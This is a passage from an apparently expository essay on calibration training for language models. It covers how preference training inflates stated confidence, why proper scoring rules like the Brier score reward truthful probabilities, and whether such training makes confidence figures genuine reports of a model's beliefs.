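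The sceptic still has to concede that the office contains a graded quantity that affects everything it decides about an applicant. If a model also contains such a quantity, and its stated probability depends on it, then that probability is informative about what the model will do, whether or not we call the quantity a belief. Researchers could look for the quantity by combining this experiment with steering. They would find the pattern of activations that goes with a high $z$, strengthen it while keeping the patient and the written reasoning the same, and see whether the stated probability, the bets and the screening decisions all change together.

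## Can training turn stated probabilities into better reports?

If a model's stated probabilities don't follow whatever guides its choices, its developer could try to train the model until they do. But nobody can look up a model's degree of belief to use as the target, so researchers train on whether the model's answers were right. This usually makes the stated probabilities better calibrated, but it may not make them better reports of the model's beliefs. More ordinary post-training can push them in the wrong direction.

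### How ordinary post-training can spoil the figures

When developers train a language model on human preferences, it learns to write answers that a reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident answers, the language model will learn to sound confident.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models for this bias. They took pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and added a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score. This preference is reasonable for a good answer, but the reward models also showed it for the worse answer of each pair. When only the worse answer had a high score, they chose it over the better one much more often than when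 neither answer had a score.

This bias is not direct evidence about human raters. The data used to train reward models seldom contain confidence scores, so the bias must have come from something else. Raters may have liked a confident tone, or the reward model may have learned from other text to associate a 10 with good things.

Leng and colleagues found that, on a set of commonsense questions, language models gave confidence scores across much of a scale from 0 to 10 before preference training, but mostly gave scores near the top afterwards. They also found that standard preference training generally improved accuracy but made calibration and discrimination worse.

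Rewarding a model only for right answers encourages guessing and does not encourage it to state doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used such a reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. After training, its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model that is right 63% of the time and writes "100%" beside every answer would get exactly these scores. The trained model's average scores on six other sets of questions also match those of a model that always writes "100%".

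Damani and colleagues' results are more mixed than their claim that ordinary training of this kind hurts calibration. On the kind of question used in training, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 as accuracy rose. On the other sets, where accuracy hardly changed, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the newer Qwen3-8B. Training on mathematics lowered the error from 0.34 to 0.32 on mathematics but raised it from 0.47 to 0.52 on other subjects.

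### Why a squared penalty favours the true chance

A developer can make the stated probability matter by scoring each answer with the Brier score, the squared penalty that de Finetti came to prefer for people. Suppose a model has a 0.7 chance of answering a question about a composer correctly.

| Stated probability | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
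| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The model does best by stating 70%. To show that this holds for any chance $p$, write the expected penalty for stating $q$ and take its derivative:

$$L(q) = p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

$$L'(q) = -2p(1-q) + 2(1-p)q = 2(q-p)$$

The derivative is negative when $q < p$, zero when $q = p$, and positive when $q > p$, so the penalty is lowest at $q = p$. Multiplying out the first line gives $L(q) = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$. The model can't avoid the first term without better information, and the second is the added penalty for stating a figure other than $p$.

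A penalty with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Many plausible penalties don't have it. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), the expected penalty for the model in the example would be 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%. Training would then push the model to state 100% whenever the chance was better than even.

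For training, the relevant chance is how often the model is right across cases it can't tell apart. If it can't distinguish one opera question from another, it does best to state its overall success rate on opera questions. Training with this penalty therefore rewards the model for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Teaching GPT-3 its own success rates

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) was an early attempt. The researchers sorted arithmetic questions into narrow types, such as additions with a certain number of digits, and measured how often GPT-3 got each type right. They then trained it to write that success rate after each answer, rather than training it on a scoring rule. This gave some odd targets. GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong, so the target for "10 × 10 = 100" might have been low even though the answer was right.

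Researchers trained GPT-3 to state probabilities for its answers to addition and subtraction questions, then tested it on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. Its stated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.22 (lower is better), compared with 0.34 for always stating the single probability that worked best on the training questions. On multiplication and division, however, both methods scored about 0.15, and the token probability of GPT-3's answers did better, at 0.10.

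The researchers chose arithmetic partly to rule out imitation. GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer-security quiz but much worse on arithmetic such as 2 × 3 × 7, so copying human confidence would have given the wrong figures. They also tried replacing the numbers with labels, and five arbitrary names, including "john" and "sam", worked very slightly better than words ranging from "lowest" to "highest". So GPT-3 didn't need the human meaning of the words. The training created a new convention, and a reader would need the researchers' key to understand "Confidence: sam".

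They also checked whether GPT-3 had only learned to state lower probabilities when a question had longer numbers. A simple statistical model that used the number of digits, the operation and the number format did worse than GPT-3 overall, but its Brier score was nearly the same on questions with several right answers (0.297 against GPT-3's 0.290). Some of what GPT-3 learned may therefore have been a similarly simple rule.

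### Training on the scoring rule

Later methods use each answer's own outcome, so they don't need to sort questions into types. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have a model answer a question and then write a confidence percentage. Before it writes the percentage, they read off the probability $w_i$ that it will write each whole number $i$ from 0 to 100. The penalty is the average Brier score over all these possible figures:

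$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. For example, if the answer is wrong and the model would write 90% with probability 0.6 and 50% with probability 0.4, the penalty is $0.6 \times 0.81 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.586$. Training then makes "90" less likely after similar answers.

Li and colleagues prove that the expected penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the figure nearest to the true chance that its answer is correct. A perfectly trained model would therefore always write the same figure for the same question and answer. That would remove the randomness that Keeling and Street object to, but it wouldn't address their further worry about where the figure comes from.

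In reinforcement learning, the model writes complete answers with figures, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. A Brier penalty alone would be a bad reward here, because the model could escape it by giving an absurd answer and stating 0%. Damani and colleagues therefore add one point for a right answer. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right and states $q$, its expected reward is

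$$p - \left[p(1-p) + (q-p)^2\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is still highest when the stated probability $q$ equals $p$, the answer's chance of being right, and it is then $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model maximizes its expected reward by also choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 0.7 chance of being right, stated at 70%, receives 0.49 on average, while an absurd answer stated at 0% receives nothing.

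*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic reward, which it describes as a betting game where higher confidence is a larger bet. The model receives $\ln q$ if it is right and $\ln(1-q)$ if it is wrong, where $q$ is its stated probability of being right. With a 0.7 chance of being right, it can expect −0.61 for stating 70% and −1.39 for stating 99%. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1, so the paper caps it. Adding a point for right answers wouldn't work with an uncapped logarithm, because a model with an even chance of being right would expect $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ for stating 50%, but could get 0 by giving an absurd answer and stating 0%. The paper avoids this problem by having the model answer first and rewarding only the stated probability.

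The table compares the three methods before and after training. Li and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, Damani and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues used Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Same kind as in training | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.69 → 0.74 |
| | Four other sets, average | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Damani and colleagues | Same kind as in training | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.54 → 0.69 |
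| | Six other sets, average | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Same kind as in training (trivia) | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 |
| | Medical exam questions | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| | Commonsense questions | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 |

The calibration error almost disappeared on familiar questions. It usually fell on new ones but stayed large, and it didn't fall on the commonsense questions. Discrimination improved in every case.

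A model can achieve most of the reduction in error on familiar questions by learning only its average success rate. On questions like those used in training, the Brier score of Damani and colleagues' model fell from 0.53 to 0.21 after training. The trained model answered 62% of these questions correctly, so stating 62% every time would have scored 0.24. The AUROC of 0.86 on trivia is much better evidence that a model has learned which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

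The training also made the model's confidence in different answers more consistent, although the reward never compared them. When Damani and colleagues' model gave different answers to the same question over repeated runs, its average confidence levels for those answers added up to about 100% on questions like those in training. On other questions, the totals were often above 100%, but closer to it than after training that rewarded only correct answers.

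### A marker for doubt

A confidence figure stated at the end of an answer comes too late to change the answer. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained one model to state a final confidence and another to mark its uncertainty while still reasoning. Their reward for the final confidence is a rearrangement of Damani and colleagues' formula. Training with this reward cut calibration error on factual questions from 0.38 to 0.05 and left accuracy about the same.

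For the marker, a right answer earns 5 points without it and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earns −2 without it and 0 with it. A model with a chance $p$ of being right should therefore use the marker when

$$3.5p > 5p - 2(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is below about 57%. (This ignores a further penalty for using it more than twice.) The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose too, from 18% to 29%, but much of that gain may have come from finishing the answer properly. The original model gave a final answer line only 59% of the time, and the trained one almost always did.

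### Models that never write a low figure

Training can fail if the model never reads or writes a low confidence figure. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, preregistered a plan to train Gemma 3 4B, a small open Google model. He sampled ten of the model's answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the target confidence by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, he kept only questions where its most common answer was right.

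The plan failed, as AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51 and accuracy fell by almost 8 percentage points. The filter had removed nearly all the low targets, so the model could do well in training by writing "95%" every time.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan. The AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.77. It was 0.50 when he shuffled the targets among the questions as a control, so the improvement depended on matching the targets to the right questions. But the model now almost always wrote "5%" or "95%". It was right 22% of the time when it wrote "5%" and 77% when it wrote "95%". These figures were badly misleading if taken literally, but useful for separating doubtful answers from fairly safe ones. Accuracy again fell by over 7 points, so the training had changed the answers as well as the figures.

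Reinforcement learning has a related problem, because a model learns only from the figures it writes. Wang and colleagues found that three open reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, and gave high figures even to most of their wrong answers. They prove that the pressure to change how often a model writes a figure is proportional to how often the model already writes that figure. Suppose a model must choose between "95%" and "30%", and 30% is correct. If it writes "30%" once in a hundred times, the initial pressure towards "30%" is about 1/25 as strong as it would be if the model wrote each figure half the time.

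They then trained Qwen3-8B with the reward of Damani and colleagues. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues say that discrimination did not improve during this training, but their final results show average AUROC on eight mathematics sets rising from 0.72 to 0.82. So the shortage of low figures seems to limit the model's learning but not prevent it.

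To fix this, they add a training stage before reinforcement learning that teaches the model to use the whole scale. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 80% for the right ones and 30% for the wrong ones, which still averages 60%. They then balance the examples so that each target appears equally often. The model learns to state probabilities from all the answers but learns reasoning only from the right ones, which also avoids the problem Cacioli's filter was meant to solve. With this stage added, the calibration error after reinforcement learning was 0.09 instead of 0.14 on mathematics, and 0.18 instead of 0.31 on other subjects.

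### A better report or a new skill?

All these methods reward accurate stated probabilities, whatever the model believes. They would reward someone who says "60%" because he is right 60% of the time, even if he is still 90% sure of each answer.

Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. Under Anthropic's constitution, as published in January 2026, its models should be calibrated and should also not convey more or less confidence than they have. A model could satisfy a scoring rule perfectly and still break Anthropic's second requirement, if its stated probabilities were accurate but didn't match its confidence.

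An optimistic view is that training connects the stated figure to a graded state the model already had, and there is some evidence for this. GPT-3 did nearly as well with 50 examples in its prompt as after full training, which would be surprising if it had to learn from scratch what makes an answer doubtful. Li and colleagues needed only 2,000 examples and four minutes to train a Llama model. It had learned to state percentages, but its choices between "high", "medium" and "low" also became more informative, with the average AUROC rising from 0.57 to 0.65. Guo and colleagues found that training changed their model's representations little overall. Before training, right and wrong answers both led to high figures in the late layers, and afterwards many wrong answers led to low ones. They conclude that training sharpened an existing structure.

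Alternatively, the model may have learned a new skill of predicting its own success, much as a teacher can predict which pupils will pass. The information it uses could already have been in the model without being a degree of belief, so the evidence from inside the model fits this view too. Li and colleagues also trained Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers, and its ratings were better calibrated than GPT-4o's own, with an average error of 0.10 against 0.16. Llama can't have been reporting GPT-4o's internal state, but it might have been reporting its own degree of belief in the answer. If Llama is 60% sure that Smetana composed the opera, it can say "60%" whoever gave that answer, so this result is weaker evidence for a new skill than it first appears.

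The two views are also closer than they sound. Suppose the colleague learns that he is right only 60% of the time about operas, and this makes him less sure of his next answer. His "60%" began as a prediction about his record and is now his degree of belief. We could tell that he had become less sure if he started checking names he used to leave unchecked.

The same test would work for a model. A researcher would first record how often it looks up a composer, withholds an answer or gives way to an objection. She would then train only its stated figures, keeping the answers fixed and rewarding no other behaviour. Suppose its figure for some answers falls from 95% to 60%. If the model was already checking those answers more than others before training, the new figure is a better report of a state it already had. If it starts to check them only after training, the training has probably changed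 its degree of belief, and the figure reports the new one. If it still never checks them, it has learned to predict its success without acting on the prediction.

The practical uses in these papers don't provide this test, because the model never decided for itself to act on its doubt. Li and colleagues show that better stated probabilities help a model correct itself, but they told it to revise every answer it gave a probability below 50%. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a separate program decided when to search for more information.

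Questions on which the model is firmly wrong would be the most revealing. Suppose it names Dvořák in every conversation, defends him against objections and never looks the opera up. An accurate report of its belief would be a high probability, but training on outcomes teaches it to state a low one. Cacioli says he derived his targets from the model's self-consistency, but he counted how many of the ten answers were right, not how many agreed. Ten identical wrong answers therefore got a target of 5%, whereas a target based on agreement would have been 95%. The 5% is more useful to the programme writer because it gives her a reason to check the name. But if the model still treated Dvořák as certain, the 5% would not report what it believed.
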